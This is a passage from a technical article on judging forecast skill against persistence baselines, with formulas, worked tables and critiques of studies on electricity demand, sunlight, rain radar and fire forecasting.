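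At $r = 0.99$, the lowest ratio is 0.9975, so even a mix with exactly the right weight and average improves on persistence by only a quarter of one percent. A model whose RMSE is 1% above that of the mix has a ratio of 1.0075 and does worse than persistence. A model's RMSE can exceed that of the mix by 2.6% at $r = 0.9$, 15% at $r = 0.5$ and 41% at $r = 0$ before the ratio reaches one. Small flaws in a model, such as a slightly wrong average, can therefore push the ratio above one at short horizons but leave it below one at long ones.

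The bound applies only to the mix in general, but for a first-order autoregressive series it is also the limit for any model that uses only the series' own history. In such a series, each departure from the average is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise, so the autocorrelation shrinks by the same factor at every step, and earlier values add nothing once the latest is known. Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, found roughly this pattern in wind speeds at Nancy in France, where the mix was the best of the simple methods they tried. A model that uses a weather forecast or satellite images can go below the bound, because it has information that the past values lack.

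*Potential root mean square error skill score* (Mayer and Yang, 2024) provides a way to include such models. Any forecast can be rescaled, by multiplying and shifting it, to make its MSE as low as possible. If its correlation with the outcomes is $\rho$, its RMSE is then $s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The mix is persistence rescaled in the same way, so its RMSE is $s\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation of persistence with the outcomes. A rescaled model therefore beats the mix when $\rho$ is greater than $r$.

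The formulas give an easier condition for beating unscaled persistence, $\rho^2 > 2r - 1$. At $r = 0.99$, a model needs a correlation above 0.98995, almost as high as that of persistence. At $r = 0.5$, any nonzero correlation is enough. Below 0.5, even a forecast with no correlation to the outcomes beats persistence, because rescaling turns it into the long-run average.

All of this concerns squared errors. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the MAE is always about 0.80 times the RMSE, so the same ratios hold for the MAE. nMAPE has no equivalent shortcut because it also depends on the level of each outcome. Mayer and Yang add that a forecaster who tunes a model to minimise the MAE should compare it with a mix also tuned to minimise the MAE.

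### One ratio at several horizons

Suppose the autocorrelation of an hourly series is $r = 0.9^h$, so that it falls by a tenth each hour. In units of the standard deviation $s$, the errors are:

| Horizon | $r$ | Persistence RMSE | Best mix RMSE | Lowest ratio for the mix | Ratio of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.900 | 0.447 | 0.436 | 0.975 | 2.24 |
| 6 hours | 0.531 | 0.968 | 0.847 | 0.875 | 1.03 |
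| 12 hours | 0.282 | 1.198 | 0.959 | 0.801 | 0.83 |
| 24 hours | 0.080 | 1.357 | 0.997 | 0.735 | 0.74 |
| 48 hours | 0.006 | 1.410 | 1.000 | 0.709 | 0.71 |

The constant forecast in the last column is the long-run average. It performs very poorly at one hour, becomes more accurate than persistence between six and seven hours, and by 24 hours is almost as good as the best mix.

An nRMSE of 0.9 means something different in each row. At one hour, it corresponds to an RMSE of 0.40 $s$, which is 8% better than the mix of the latest value and the average, so the model must be using other information. At six hours, the RMSE is 0.87 $s$, slightly worse than the mix but better than the average. At 24 hours, it is 1.22 $s$, so the model beats persistence by 10% but has an error 22% larger than always forecasting the average.

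Multiplying a model's nRMSE by $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$ gives its error relative to climatology. If the result is above one, the long-run average would have been more accurate. In *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (Patel, Arcomano and colleagues, 2024), a model's error in forecasting an El Niño index reaches the climatology error at about 5 months and the persistence error at about 5.5 months, so for the half-month in between the model is more accurate than persistence but less accurate than climatology.

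### When the series is not stationary

Measured errors differ from what these formulas predict, sometimes by a lot. Voyant and colleagues computed the errors of persistence and the mix for hourly sunlight at Ajaccio in Corsica, applying both methods to the clear-sky index. One hour ahead, the RMSE was 22.1% of the average sunlight for persistence and 21.3% for the mix, a ratio of 0.96, which the formula would give for an autocorrelation of about 0.86. Four hours ahead, the errors were 47.6% and 32.5%, a ratio of 0.68. This is below 0.71, the lowest value the formula gives unless the autocorrelation is negative.

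Unequal variance is a likely cause. The clear-sky index is unreliable when the sun is low, because both the measured and the cloudless values are small. A poor reading from just after sunrise becomes a large error when multiplied by the cloudless value for noon. If departures at the origin have a standard deviation of $a$ instead of $s$, the persistence MSE becomes

$$a^2 + s^2 - 2ras$$

With $a = 2s$ and $r = 0.2$, the persistence RMSE is 2.05 times that of climatology, well above the usual ceiling of 1.41.

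Persistence can also beat the mix. In theory this is impossible, because the mix with the best weight does at least as well as the mix with a weight of 1, which is persistence itself. Voyant and colleagues forecast sunlight on a tilted surface on the Greek island of Tilos, using measurements taken every 15 minutes. For forecasts 15 minutes ahead, persistence had an error of 13.5% and the mix 19.3%. They set the weight equal to the autocorrelation, which is the best choice only if the series is stationary.

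A change in the average level favours persistence over climatology. If this year's demand is higher than the historical average by half a standard deviation, climatology's MSE rises to $1.25s^2$, while the persistence error is unchanged because the latest reading already includes the shift. The two errors are then equal at $r = 0.375$ instead of $r = 0.5$. For the series in the table, persistence would have a lower error than climatology for about nine hours instead of six and a half.

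A random walk is the extreme case because it has no long-run average to return to. Its persistence RMSE grows with the square root of the horizon without levelling off, and the lowest possible ratio is one at every horizon.

Sunlight across the United States behaves more like a stationary series. In *Predictability and forecast skill of solar irradiance over the contiguous United States*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) calculated the error of the mix from two years of hourly satellite estimates. The error rose quickly over the first hours and generally levelled off within a day, close to the error of climatology.

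They also estimated the smallest error any model could achieve. A European weather centre runs its model once normally and 50 more times from slightly altered starting conditions, and the gap between the runs indicates how quickly unavoidable uncertainty about the starting conditions grows. The gap barely widened over the first six hours but kept growing for days. The ratio of this smallest error to the mix's error was therefore lower at six hours than at one hour or three days. Harder forecasts do not always have higher ratios, because the benchmark's error may grow faster than the best model's. The exact size of the smallest achievable error is less certain, because the method uses the weather model's error growth to approximate the atmosphere's.

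### The mix as the reference

Murphy argued that evaluators should use the most accurate naive method as the reference. Under the stationary formulas, the mix is always the most accurate, so switching from last-value persistence to the mix lowers skill scores. In the example above, a model with an RMSE of 0.9 $s$ at 24 hours has a skill of 34% against last-value persistence and 10% against the mix. At one hour the change is small, because the two references give nearly the same forecast.

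*Verification of deterministic solar forecasts* (Yang, Alessandrini and colleagues, 2020) recommends skill scores based on RMSE, with the mix of persistence and the average as the reference, so that a model can't score well at long horizons merely by staying near the average. This baseline is slightly harder to reproduce because it requires estimating the average and the autocorrelation from past data, and the Tilos result shows that these estimates can be poor.

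The choice of reference can also change the shape of a skill curve. Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez found that skill peaked at a horizon of about 30 minutes, whereas in a Paris study of similar models it kept rising with the horizon. They attributed the difference to how persistence behaves at each site, because a simple model that used only past sunlight readings showed the same contrast.

### Daily persistence has the same error all day

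For any horizon up to 24 hours, daily persistence copies the same observation, the one from 24 hours before the target, so its error does not change with the horizon.

To see this in the formulas, write each observation as $y_t = m_t + d_t$, where $m_t$ is the usual value for that time of day and $d_t$ is the departure from it. The usual values for the target and for the same time a day earlier are equal, so they cancel. If the departures have variance $s^2$ and an autocorrelation of $r_{24}$ at 24 hours, then

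$$\text{MSE}_{\text{daily}} = 2s^2(1 - r_{24})$$

The benchmark's error does not depend on the horizon $h$ within each 24-hour range. For forecasts 24 to 48 hours ahead, the copied reading has to come from two days before the target, so the error rises to $2s^2(1 - r_{48})$ throughout that range.

Last-value persistence is sensitive to the daily cycle. Its MSE, averaged over all forecast origins, is

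$$\text{MSE}_{\text{last}}(h) = \overline{(m_{t+h} - m_t)^2} + 2s^2(1-r)$$

where the bar denotes an average over the day. Suppose a region's usual demand follows a smooth wave, 150 MW either side of 900 MW, and departures from it have a standard deviation of 50 MW and an autocorrelation of $0.9^h$. A model that knows the daily wave and applies the best mix to the departures has these errors:

| Horizon | Model RMSE | Last-value RMSE | Daily RMSE | nRMSE against last-value | nRMSE against daily |
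|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 22 MW | 36 MW | 68 MW | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| 6 hours | 42 MW | 158 MW | 68 MW | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 12 hours | 48 MW | 220 MW | 68 MW | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 18 hours | 49 MW | 164 MW | 68 MW | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 24 hours | 50 MW | 68 MW | 68 MW | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Against daily persistence, the ratio rises throughout, because the model loses accuracy while the benchmark's error stays the same. Against last-value persistence, the ratio falls for the first twelve hours as the benchmark gets worse, then rises as the target's time of day gets closer to that of the forecast origin. At 24 hours the two baselines copy the same observation, so the ratios are equal. In a series without a daily cycle, the ratio to last-value persistence does not rise again, and for a good model it tends to keep falling towards 0.71.

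In this example, last-value persistence is the stronger baseline for the first two hours, and daily persistence is stronger for the rest of the day. A ratio below one against the weaker baseline is little evidence of skill. One hour ahead, a model with an RMSE of 40 MW has an nRMSE of 0.59 against daily persistence but 1.12 against last-value persistence. Twelve hours ahead, a model with errors 50% larger than those in the table has an nRMSE of 0.33 against last-value persistence but 1.06 against daily persistence.

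Forecasters can also combine the latest observation with the value from the previous cycle. In *Symmetry-Constrained Forecasting of Periodically Correlated Energy Processes*, Voyant, Banes and colleagues (2026) give the latest observation a weight of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+r)$ and the previous cycle's value the remainder. At very short horizons, when $r$ is near 1, the rule is almost the same as last-value persistence. When $r$ is zero, the two values get equal weight, which reduces the error from 1.41 $s$ to 1.22 $s$ if they are unrelated to each other and to the outcome. The rule assumes that correlations over nearly a full cycle are negligible, which is doubtful for electricity demand, where yesterday's departure from the usual pattern often carries over to today.

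Voyant and colleagues tested a range of naive forecasts on 100 artificial series with a regular cycle. Combinations of last-value persistence and the previous cycle did best one and three steps ahead. Six steps ahead, the best methods were repeating the previous cycle and a method like clear-sky persistence, which scales a reference curve by the latest reading. Nine steps ahead, a mix of climatology and persistence did best. The regular cycle in these series helps any forecast that copies the previous cycle, so the ranking could differ for real demand or wind. On real sunlight data from 68 Spanish stations, repeating the previous day's values also became more useful as the horizon lengthened towards six hours.

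## How the benchmark's strength changes with the time of day

A town's electricity demand barely changes between two and three in the morning, so last-value persistence, which repeats the last reading, is accurate. Demand climbs steeply between six and seven, and persistence is then much less accurate. A model that makes the same error in both hours can therefore have a ratio above one in the first hour and well below one in the second, which a single ratio for the whole day does not show.

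### Splitting the error by clock time

As before, $m_t$ is the usual value for a time of day and $d_t$ the departure from it. The formula given earlier for last-value persistence averages the squared error over every origin in the day. For a single origin time and horizon, the error splits into the same two parts:

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{last}}(t,h) = (m_{t+h} - m_t)^2 + v^2$$

Here $v$, the random variation, is the root mean square change in the departure over $h$ steps. Suppose a town's usual demand is flat at night and rises by 20 MW in one morning hour. At both times, the random variation over an hour is 3 MW and a model's RMSE is 5 MW.

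| Target hour | Change in the daily curve | Random variation | Persistence RMSE | Model RMSE | nRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0 MW | 3 MW | 3.0 MW | 5 MW | 1.67 |
| Morning rise | 20 MW | 3 MW | 20.2 MW | 5 MW | 0.25 |
| Both hours pooled | | | 14.5 MW | 5 MW | 0.35 |

The pooled ratio is close to the morning ratio because the squared persistence error is much larger in the morning (409) than at night (9). The plain average of the two ratios, which weights both hours equally, is 0.96. The squared error is $5^2$ for the model and $3^2$ plus the square of the curve's movement for persistence. Since $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$, the model has a lower error than persistence in any hour when the curve moves by more than 4 MW, and a higher error when it moves by less.

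The pooled figure also depends on how many hours of each kind it includes. Suppose the curve falls back by 20 MW in one evening hour and is flat for the other 22 hours. The nRMSE for the whole day is then 0.77, even though persistence is more accurate in 22 of the 24 hours. Real models, like persistence, usually make larger errors during steep rises, so the contrast between hours is often milder.

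Over longer horizons, the persistence error depends much more on the difference in usual demand between the start and end of the forecast than on how steep the demand curve is at either time. Take the region from the earlier example, whose usual demand follows a smooth wave 150 MW either side of 900 MW, and let the peak come at 18:00. Usual demand is about 1,006 MW at both 15:00 and 21:00, so a last-value persistence forecast from the first time to the second has only random error, with an RMSE of 48 MW. Between 09:00 and 15:00, usual demand rises by 212 MW, and the RMSE is 218 MW. The model from that example has an RMSE of 42 MW at this six-hour horizon, so its ratio is 0.88 for the first forecast and 0.19 for the second.

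### Daily persistence and the steadiness of each hour

The earlier formula for daily persistence gave one error for the whole day, because it assumed that departures from the usual curve vary equally at every hour. If $s_t$ is the standard deviation of the departures at clock time $t$, and $r_t$ is the correlation between one day's departure at that time and the next day's, the error differs from hour to hour:

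$$\text{MSE}_{\text{daily}}(t) = 2s_t^2(1 - r_t)$$

The error of daily persistence at a given hour depends on how much demand at that hour differs from one day to the next, and the steepness of the daily demand curve has no effect. Suppose the standard deviation of demand across days is 10 MW at 04:00 and 40 MW at 18:00, with a correlation of 0.6 between consecutive days at both times. Daily persistence then has an RMSE of 8.9 MW at 04:00 and 35.8 MW at 18:00. A model with RMSEs of 10 MW and 18 MW at those times has ratios of 1.12 and 0.50. Its error in megawatts is smaller at 04:00, but it is more accurate than persistence only at 18:00.

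The working week makes the accuracy of daily persistence vary more between hours. If demand at 10:00 is 100 MW higher on weekdays than at weekends, daily persistence is wrong by 100 MW twice a week, because it forecasts Saturday from Friday and Monday from Sunday. These two errors alone give an RMSE of 53 MW. If the difference at 03:00 is only 10 MW, the errors on those two days give an RMSE of about 5 MW.

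The two naive forecasts are strong at different hours. When an office district draws steady power from 10:00 to 16:00, at a level that depends on the day's temperature, last-value persistence is more accurate than daily persistence. Daily persistence is the better forecast during a steep evening rise that comes at the same time every day.

A daily pattern in forecast errors can come from the series itself, as it does with electricity prices. In *Statistical electricity price forecasting*, Sgarlato (2023) forecast German prices for each hour of the next three days, once a day from October 2022 to April 2023. The RMSE had a pronounced daily pattern because prices vary more during the day than at night. When Sgarlato divided each hour's RMSE by the standard deviation of prices in that hour, the pattern faded or even reversed. The standard deviation is closely related to the error of daily persistence,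 whose RMSE is 1.41 times the standard deviation if one day's departures from the mean don't help predict the next day's. Sgarlato's solar power forecasts had high relative errors early in the morning and late in the evening, when there was little output to predict.

An evaluation with one forecast a day cannot separate the effect of the time of day from that of the horizon. If every forecast starts at midnight, the seven-hour forecast is always for 07:00, so a high error could come from the length of the horizon or from the morning rise. The European power benchmark that issues every forecast at 11:30 has the same limitation. Separating the two effects requires forecasts issued at many times of day.

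### Reading a map of hour and horizon

An evaluator with forecasts from many origins can compute one ratio for each pair of origin time and horizon and plot the ratios as a map. Suppose daily persistence has an RMSE of 15 MW for targets at midnight, 30 MW at 06:00, 40 MW at noon and 36 MW at 18:00. A model's RMSE is 12 MW at four hours ahead, 15 MW at ten, 18 MW at sixteen and 20 MW at twenty-two, regardless of the target time. Each cell below gives the target time followed by the nRMSE.

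| Origin | 4 hours ahead | 10 hours ahead | 16 hours ahead | 22 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 06:00, 0.40 | noon, 0.38 | 18:00, 0.50 | midnight, 1.33 |
| 08:00 | noon, 0.30 | 18:00, 0.42 | midnight, 1.20 | 06:00, 0.67 |
| 14:00 | 18:00, 0.33 | midnight, 1.00 | 06:00, 0.60 | noon, 0.50 |
| 20:00 | midnight, 0.80 | 06:00, 0.50 | noon, 0.45 | 18:00, 0.56 |

The highest ratios lie along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Every cell on that line is a forecast for midnight, because starting six hours earlier and forecasting six hours further ahead gives the same target time. A contour line drawn at one encloses the cells where persistence matches or beats the model. Here it encloses the midnight cells at horizons of ten hours or more.

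The direction of a stripe helps to identify its cause. If the benchmark is strong at a particular target hour, the stripe is diagonal. If the model had poor data at one time of day, every forecast issued then would be worse, and the stripe would run along a row. If the model is weak at one horizon whatever the hour, the stripe runs down a column.

Averaging each column hides most of this variation. In the 22-hour column, the mean ratio is 0.76 and the ratio of pooled errors is 0.63, so a chart of either against the horizon would show the model well ahead of persistence at 22 hours, even though its error for midnight targets is a third larger than that of persistence.

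### The Swiss distribution-grid study

Nespoli, Medici and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Demand Forecasting Benchmark for the Distribution Grid*, drew maps of this kind for the local electricity network in Rolle, Switzerland. They started with 62 meters in substations and street cabinets and discarded those with less than a year of data or gaps of more than an hour. This left 24 series with an average load of 81 kilowatts. They summed these in groups to make seven more series, for the whole network, its two halves and its four quarters.

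The data ran from January 2018 to January 2019 at ten-minute intervals. Each forecast covered the next 24 hours in 144 steps, using recent load, the calendar and a commercial weather forecast. The researchers divided the year into ten-day blocks, trained on the first seven days of each block and tested on the ninth, leaving out the eighth and tenth so that the training and test data would not overlap. They ran this procedure ten times, shifting the blocks by a day each time, to test every part of the year. The models therefore learned from days both before and after each test day.

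For each step ahead $h$ and each step of the day $d$, they computed the RMSE within each of the ten rounds, or folds, and averaged the ten results:

$$\text{RMSE}_{d,h} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{f=1}^{10}\sqrt{\frac{1}{|J_{h,d,f}|}\sum_{j \in J_{h,d,f}} e_j^2}$$

$J_{h,d,f}$ is the set of forecasts in fold $f$ for that step of the day and that horizon, and $e_j$ is the error of forecast $j$. They also divided each MAPE value by the corresponding value for persistence. Each map has 144 × 144, or 20,736, ratios. With a year of daily tests, each cell has only about 37 forecasts of a series per fold, so a single cell just above one is weak evidence. A broad region above one is more convincing, though neighbouring cells share much of the same weather and the same unusual days.

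Nespoli and colleagues tested four established methods:

- ARMAX is a regression on weather and calendar data, past loads and its own past errors. They fitted a separate model to each training block and averaged the forecasts.
- Holt-Winters smoothing updates a running estimate of the level of the load and of its daily and weekly cycles.
- Nearest neighbours finds the past situations most similar to the present one and averages the loads that followed them.
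- LightGBM builds many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. Like nearest neighbours, it had a separate model for each of the 144 steps.

For all four methods, the highest ratios on the maps were near the antidiagonal. Nespoli and colleagues concluded that persistence is very accurate for a few hours around midnight. They did not explain why this happens at midnight and not at, say, four in the morning. A ratio can also be high because the model does badly, which maps of the undivided errors would show but the ratio maps alone cannot.

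Nearest neighbours and LightGBM beat persistence in every cell, for both RMSE and MAPE, so the regions where persistence won belong to ARMAX and Holt-Winters. The models' average MAPE was as follows:

| Model | Whole network | Average single series | Compared with persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMAX | 8.2% | 21.8% | Better for the first few steps, then rapidly worse, especially on single series |
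| Holt-Winters | 7.2% | 14.9% | Lower RMSE at every horizon when averaged over the day |
| Nearest neighbours | 4.9% | 13.8% | Better at every hour and horizon |
| LightGBM | 3.0% | 9.8% | Better at every hour and horizon |

RMSE put the four models in the same order. The published averages don't include persistence, so readers can't recompute the overall ratios from them. The curves of nRMSE and nMAPE against the horizon are averages of the ratios on the maps. Like the 0.96 in the earlier example, they give the midnight hours as much weight as hours when persistence was poor.

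ARMAX consistently forecast too little load in the middle of the day. Nespoli and colleagues give the lengths of the two Holt-Winters cycles as 96 and 672 steps and describe them as a day and a week. At ten-minute intervals, though, a day has 144 steps and a week 1,008, while 96 and 672 would be right for quarter-hourly data. If the model was actually run with these values, its shorter cycle was 16 hours, and its ratios are weak evidence of what the method can do.

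They also adjusted the LightGBM forecasts so that the single-series forecasts added up to the group forecasts. This lowered the RMSE by up to 10% for the larger groups but by less than 1% on average for single series.

### Which persistence the Swiss study probably used

Nespoli and colleagues never define their persistence model. Daily persistence is the likeliest candidate, but this is an inference from the results.

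The main evidence is the stripe at midnight, which means that the benchmark was strong for midnight targets whether the forecast was issued two hours earlier or twenty. Daily persistence produces this pattern because its error depends only on the target time. Last-value persistence would be strong wherever the usual load was the same at the origin and the target. With a smooth daily wave, that happens when the peak or trough falls halfway between the two. Along such a stripe, the origin would move only one hour earlier for every two hours added to the horizon, so the stripe would have half the slope.

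The results at the shortest horizons also suggest that the baseline is daily persistence. All four methods beat it over the first few steps, including nearest neighbours, which Nespoli and colleagues criticise for performing poorly there because it cannot identify which inputs matter most at each step. A method with that flaw would be unlikely to beat the latest reading ten minutes ahead, which is normally very hard to do, but yesterday's value is much easier to beat at such short range. ARMAX's rapid decline is also consistent with a daily baseline, since a model's error ratio to daily persistence tends to rise with the horizon.

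Load forecasters do use "persistence" in this seasonal sense. Kychkin and Chasparis (2025), for instance, use it for a forecast that averages the same clock interval over earlier days. Such an average, or weekly persistence, would also produce a stripe at midnight, so we cannot tell from the maps which of these baselines was used.

Two of the same researchers used the data again in *Multivariate Boosted Trees and Applications to Forecasting and Control* (2020). They divided the errors of a new method by those of two LightGBM forecasters, so a ratio above one in that paper means the new method had larger errors than a strong model. These ratios don't measure the strength of the earlier baseline. The paper also reports that the load is strongly correlated in the early morning and evening and less clearly so during the day. Strong correlation makes $v$ small, which would favour last-value persistence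 in those hours unless the daily curve was rising or falling steeply.

If the baseline was daily persistence, the 2019 maps do not show whether any of the four models could beat the latest meter reading as a forecast ten or twenty minutes ahead. Maps redrawn with last-value persistence in the denominator could have ratios above one along the left edge, even for LightGBM.

### Why sunlight needs a different persistence

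Last-value persistence forecasts sunlight less accurately near sunrise and sunset, when sunlight changes quickly, than around noon. Suppose the sun rises at 06:00 and sets at 18:00, and sunlight on a cloudless day follows half a sine wave with a peak of 1,000 watts per square metre (W/m²) at noon. A persistence forecast that repeats the value from an hour earlier is off by 241 W/m² at 08:00, 34 at noon and 259 at 18:00. A model with an RMSE of 50 W/m² at all three times therefore has ratios of 0.21, 1.47 and 0.19. The ratios at 08:00 and 18:00 are low because persistence ignores the sun's movement, and a forecast based only on the sun's position would have even lower ones.

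Clear-sky persistence removes the sun's movement from the comparison. If $C_t$ is the cloudless value and $k_t$ the clear-sky index, the forecast is $k_t C_{t+h}$ and the error is

$$y_{t+h} - k_t C_{t+h} = C_{t+h}\,(k_{t+h} - k_t)$$

On the cloudless day the index never changes, so the error is zero all day. On other days, the error is the change in the index multiplied by the cloudless value at the target time, so the same change produces a larger error at noon than in the late afternoon. Paletta, Arbod and Lasenby (2022) point out in *Omnivision forecasting* that allowing for the sun's movement matters more as the horizon grows.

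Daily persistence accounts for the sun's position differently, by reusing the value from the same clock time a day earlier, when the sun was in almost the same place. But it also copies yesterday's clouds. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) describes persistence for solar power as the output at the same time on the previous day, or one step earlier at very short horizons, so the meaning of the term can depend on the horizon. For day-ahead forecasts, the article's clear-sky persistence uses the index from 48 hours earlier to avoid copying a value that does not exist yet.

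### Low sun

The clear-sky index is unreliable when the sun is low, and this causes larger forecast errors in the morning than in the afternoon. Suppose that on a clear morning the cloudless value soon after sunrise is 20 W/m², but a small calibration error makes the sensor read 26. The index is then 1.3. An hour later the cloudless value is 250, so clear-sky persistence forecasts 325, which is 75 W/m² too high. The forecast has multiplied the 6 W/m² sensor error by $C_{t+h}/C_t$, here 12.5. In the afternoon the cloudless value is falling, so this factor is below one and the same sensor error shrinks. Clear-sky persistence is therefore least reliable in the first hour or two of daylight, when a model can easily beat it.

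Some researchers deal with this by setting a minimum value for the divisor. *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) compares three references for next-day solar power in daylight hours: yesterday's output, the average for each month and hour, and a scaled version of persistence. The scaled version divides yesterday's output by the output that yesterday's sunlight would normally produce, using a minimum divisor of 1, then multiplies the result by the output that the target day's sunlight would normally produce. It was the most accurate of the three, but it uses a weather product's sunlight data for the target day, so it contains more information than a persistence forecast normally would.

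Paletta and colleagues, like many other groups who forecast sunlight from photographs of the sky, instead discard readings taken when the sun is less than 10° above the horizon. Near Paris, where their instruments are, the sun takes about an hour to climb 10° at the equinox and another hour to descend. At 60° north it takes about 80 minutes each way, and in late December the sun there never reaches 7°, so the rule removes whole days. A ratio from such a study applies to the middle of the day and, at high latitudes, mostly to the lighter half of the year.

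### Low errors and negative skill

Clear-sky persistence accounts for the sun's movement, so its error depends mainly on how fast the clouds change. It is therefore hard to beat on a calm day, as persistence was at night in the electricity example.

In *Deep Learning Multi-Horizon Irradiance Nowcasting*, Eriksen, Nygård and colleagues (2026) forecast sunlight at Kjeller, Norway (60° north), in ten-second steps up to fifteen minutes ahead. They trained three neural networks on 29 days and tested them on seven later days between April and July 2024, leaving out readings taken when the sun was less than 10° above the horizon. All three used recent sunlight readings and pictures from cameras pointed at the sky. One took the raw pictures, one took maps of cloud cover, movement and height computed from the pictures, and one took a few summary numbers from those maps, such as the share of the sky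 covered by cloud.

Over all seven days, all three beat clear-sky persistence at horizons longer than a minute. The network with the summary numbers did best, with an average RMSE of 87.0 W/m² and an average skill of 5.7% beyond one minute. On the four calm days, the networks had low RMSEs, from 10 to 75 W/m², but their skill was mostly below zero. On the three changeable days, RMSE ranged from 30 to 210 W/m² and skill was generally higher, reaching at most 13%.

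Of the four calm days, one was cloudless, one had thin cloud throughout, and two had thick cloud that let through only about a fifth of the reference sunlight, but the index was steady on all four. Eriksen and colleagues measured the index's root mean square change from one ten-second reading to the next, which was between 0.002 and 0.006 on the calm days and between 0.023 and 0.061 on the changeable ones. With a reference value of 800 W/m², this corresponds to a persistence error ten seconds ahead of roughly 2 to 5 W/m² on a calm day and 18 to 49 W/m² on a changeable one. A network can hardly improve on an error of 2 W/m², and small additional errors make it worse than persistence. Pooling the seven days hides these losses, just as pooling the hours did in the town example.

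Paletta and colleagues had found the same pattern near Paris, with larger differences. Their network forecast sunlight 10 to 60 minutes ahead from sky and satellite images and recent readings. They chose five clear days, five days with broken cloud and five overcast days from the 2019 test data. The persistence errors in this table are calculated from the RMSE and skill they reported at 30 minutes.

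| Conditions | Network RMSE | Skill | nRMSE | Persistence RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 19.9 W/m² | −46% | 1.46 | about 14 W/m² |
| Overcast | 80.8 W/m² | −26% | 1.26 | about 64 W/m² |
| Broken cloud | 171.3 W/m² | 27% | 0.73 | about 235 W/m² |
| All test data | 125.9 W/m² | 24% | 0.76 | 165 W/m² |

The network's error was nearly nine times as large on days of broken cloud as on clear days, while persistence's error was about seventeen times as large. The network's skill relative to persistence was highest on the days when its absolute error was largest. Its result for all the test data is close to its result for broken cloud, because those days account for most of the squared error.

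On clear days the network's largest errors came around midday, when sunlight is strongest. Paletta and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of estimating the amount of sunlight from an image. Clear-sky persistence avoids this problem because it starts from a measurement. A version of the network given only satellite images, with no recent measurements, had skill between −236% and −312% on the clear days.

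A positive skill on changeable days does not necessarily mean that a network can predict clouds. In an earlier comparison of four network designs, *Benchmarking of Deep Learning Irradiance Forecasting Models from Sky Images*, Paletta, Arbod and Lasenby (2021) reached a skill of 20.4% ten minutes ahead, but the forecasts lagged behind changes in sunlight. The baseline was a "very smart persistence model", which reduces the largest errors of the ordinary one. In the 2022 study, on one day of broken cloud, the hour-ahead forecasts stayed within a range of about 200 W/m² while measured sunlight varied by about 800. Staying near the middle lowers the RMSE when the sky is unsettled, as does mixing the latest value with the average.

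Persistence error can still be a useful measure of difficulty, despite the contrast between calm and changeable conditions. *SolarBench* (2026), a collection of sunlight data from sites around the world, reports persistence errors one hour ahead of 19% of average sunlight at Nottingham in England and 38% at Akwatia in Ghana. Across models and horizons, neural networks also did badly at the sites where persistence did badly, with correlations typically above 0.85. Persistence is therefore better supported as a guide to difficulty for sunlight over short horizons than for wind power. But a high correlation requires only that the two errors rise together, and the ratio between them can still change. Near Paris, both errors rose from clear days to broken cloud, but the ratio of the network's error to the persistence error fell from 1.46 to 0.73.

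## Which real forecasts fall behind persistence, and at which horizons

As the horizon grows, a model's ratio to persistence can start above one and fall below it, start below one and rise, or stay close to one throughout. Published results include all three patterns, and the behavior of the series usually explains which one appears. Many evaluations report only an average over several horizons, which can hide the horizon at which the ratio crosses one.

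### Above one first, below one later

Rain over the next hour and a half gives a clear example. In *Physics-Based Deep Spatiotemporal Hyperlocal Radar Nowcasting with a Multi-Variable U-Net*, Sunil, Rashid and colleagues (2026) forecast radar maps of rain around Mumbai. Radar measures raindrop echoes in dBZ, a logarithmic scale on which heavier rain has higher values. Their neural network, trained on scans from May to August 2023, takes the latest scan, including how fast the rain is moving towards or away from the radar, and produces twelve maps 7.5 minutes apart. The baseline is last-value persistence.

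| Horizon | Network RMSE | Persistence RMSE | nRMSE | Network correlation with outcome | Persistence correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 3.411 dBZ | 2.315 dBZ | 1.47 | 0.846 | 0.897 |
| 31 minutes | 4.275 dBZ | 4.310 dBZ | 0.99 | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| 54 minutes | 4.416 dBZ | 4.801 dBZ | 0.92 | 0.768 | 0.712 |
| 85 minutes | 4.746 dBZ | 5.461 dBZ | 0.87 | 0.714 | 0.629 |

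Between the first row and the last, the network's error rises by 39% and the persistence error by 136%.

Sunil and colleagues argue that no trained model could beat persistence at the first step, because the storms have hardly had time to change. That explains why the ratio is not far below one, but a network that copied its input would have a ratio of exactly one, so the extra error that raises it to 1.47 comes from the network. Blurring is a likely cause, since the network's maps had less fine detail than the real ones even 8 minutes ahead. Sunil and colleagues also did not train the network for the lowest RMSE alone. They gave errors in heavy rain up to 2.5 times the weight of errors in light rain and added terms for the overall pattern.

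Blurring raises the RMSE at 7.5 minutes, when most showers are still close to where the last scan showed them. After 85 minutes, many of the sharp edges in the old scan are in the wrong place, so a blurred map has a lower RMSE. The earlier formula for the best mix of persistence and the average gives a rough estimate of this effect. With a correlation of 0.629, shrinking the last scan towards the map's average would give a ratio of about 0.90, provided the map's average and spread stay the same. The network's ratio was 0.87, so much of its advantage at 85 minutes may not depend on predicting how storms develop.

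Forecasts with longer steps can miss the early part of the curve altogether. *A Graph Neural Network for Global Daily Fire Radiative Power Prediction* (2026) covers forecasts of the heat that satellites detect from fires, which smoke forecasters use to estimate emissions. In practice, they often hold the latest observation fixed for the whole forecast. Against that baseline, the network reduced the MSE by these amounts on a grid of 0.1 degrees:

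| Horizon | MSE reduction, 2023 | nRMSE, 2023 | MSE reduction, 2024 | nRMSE, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 32% | 0.82 | 24% | 0.87 |
| 3 days | 40% | 0.77 | 31% | 0.83 |
| 7 days | 43% | 0.75 | 40% | 0.77 |

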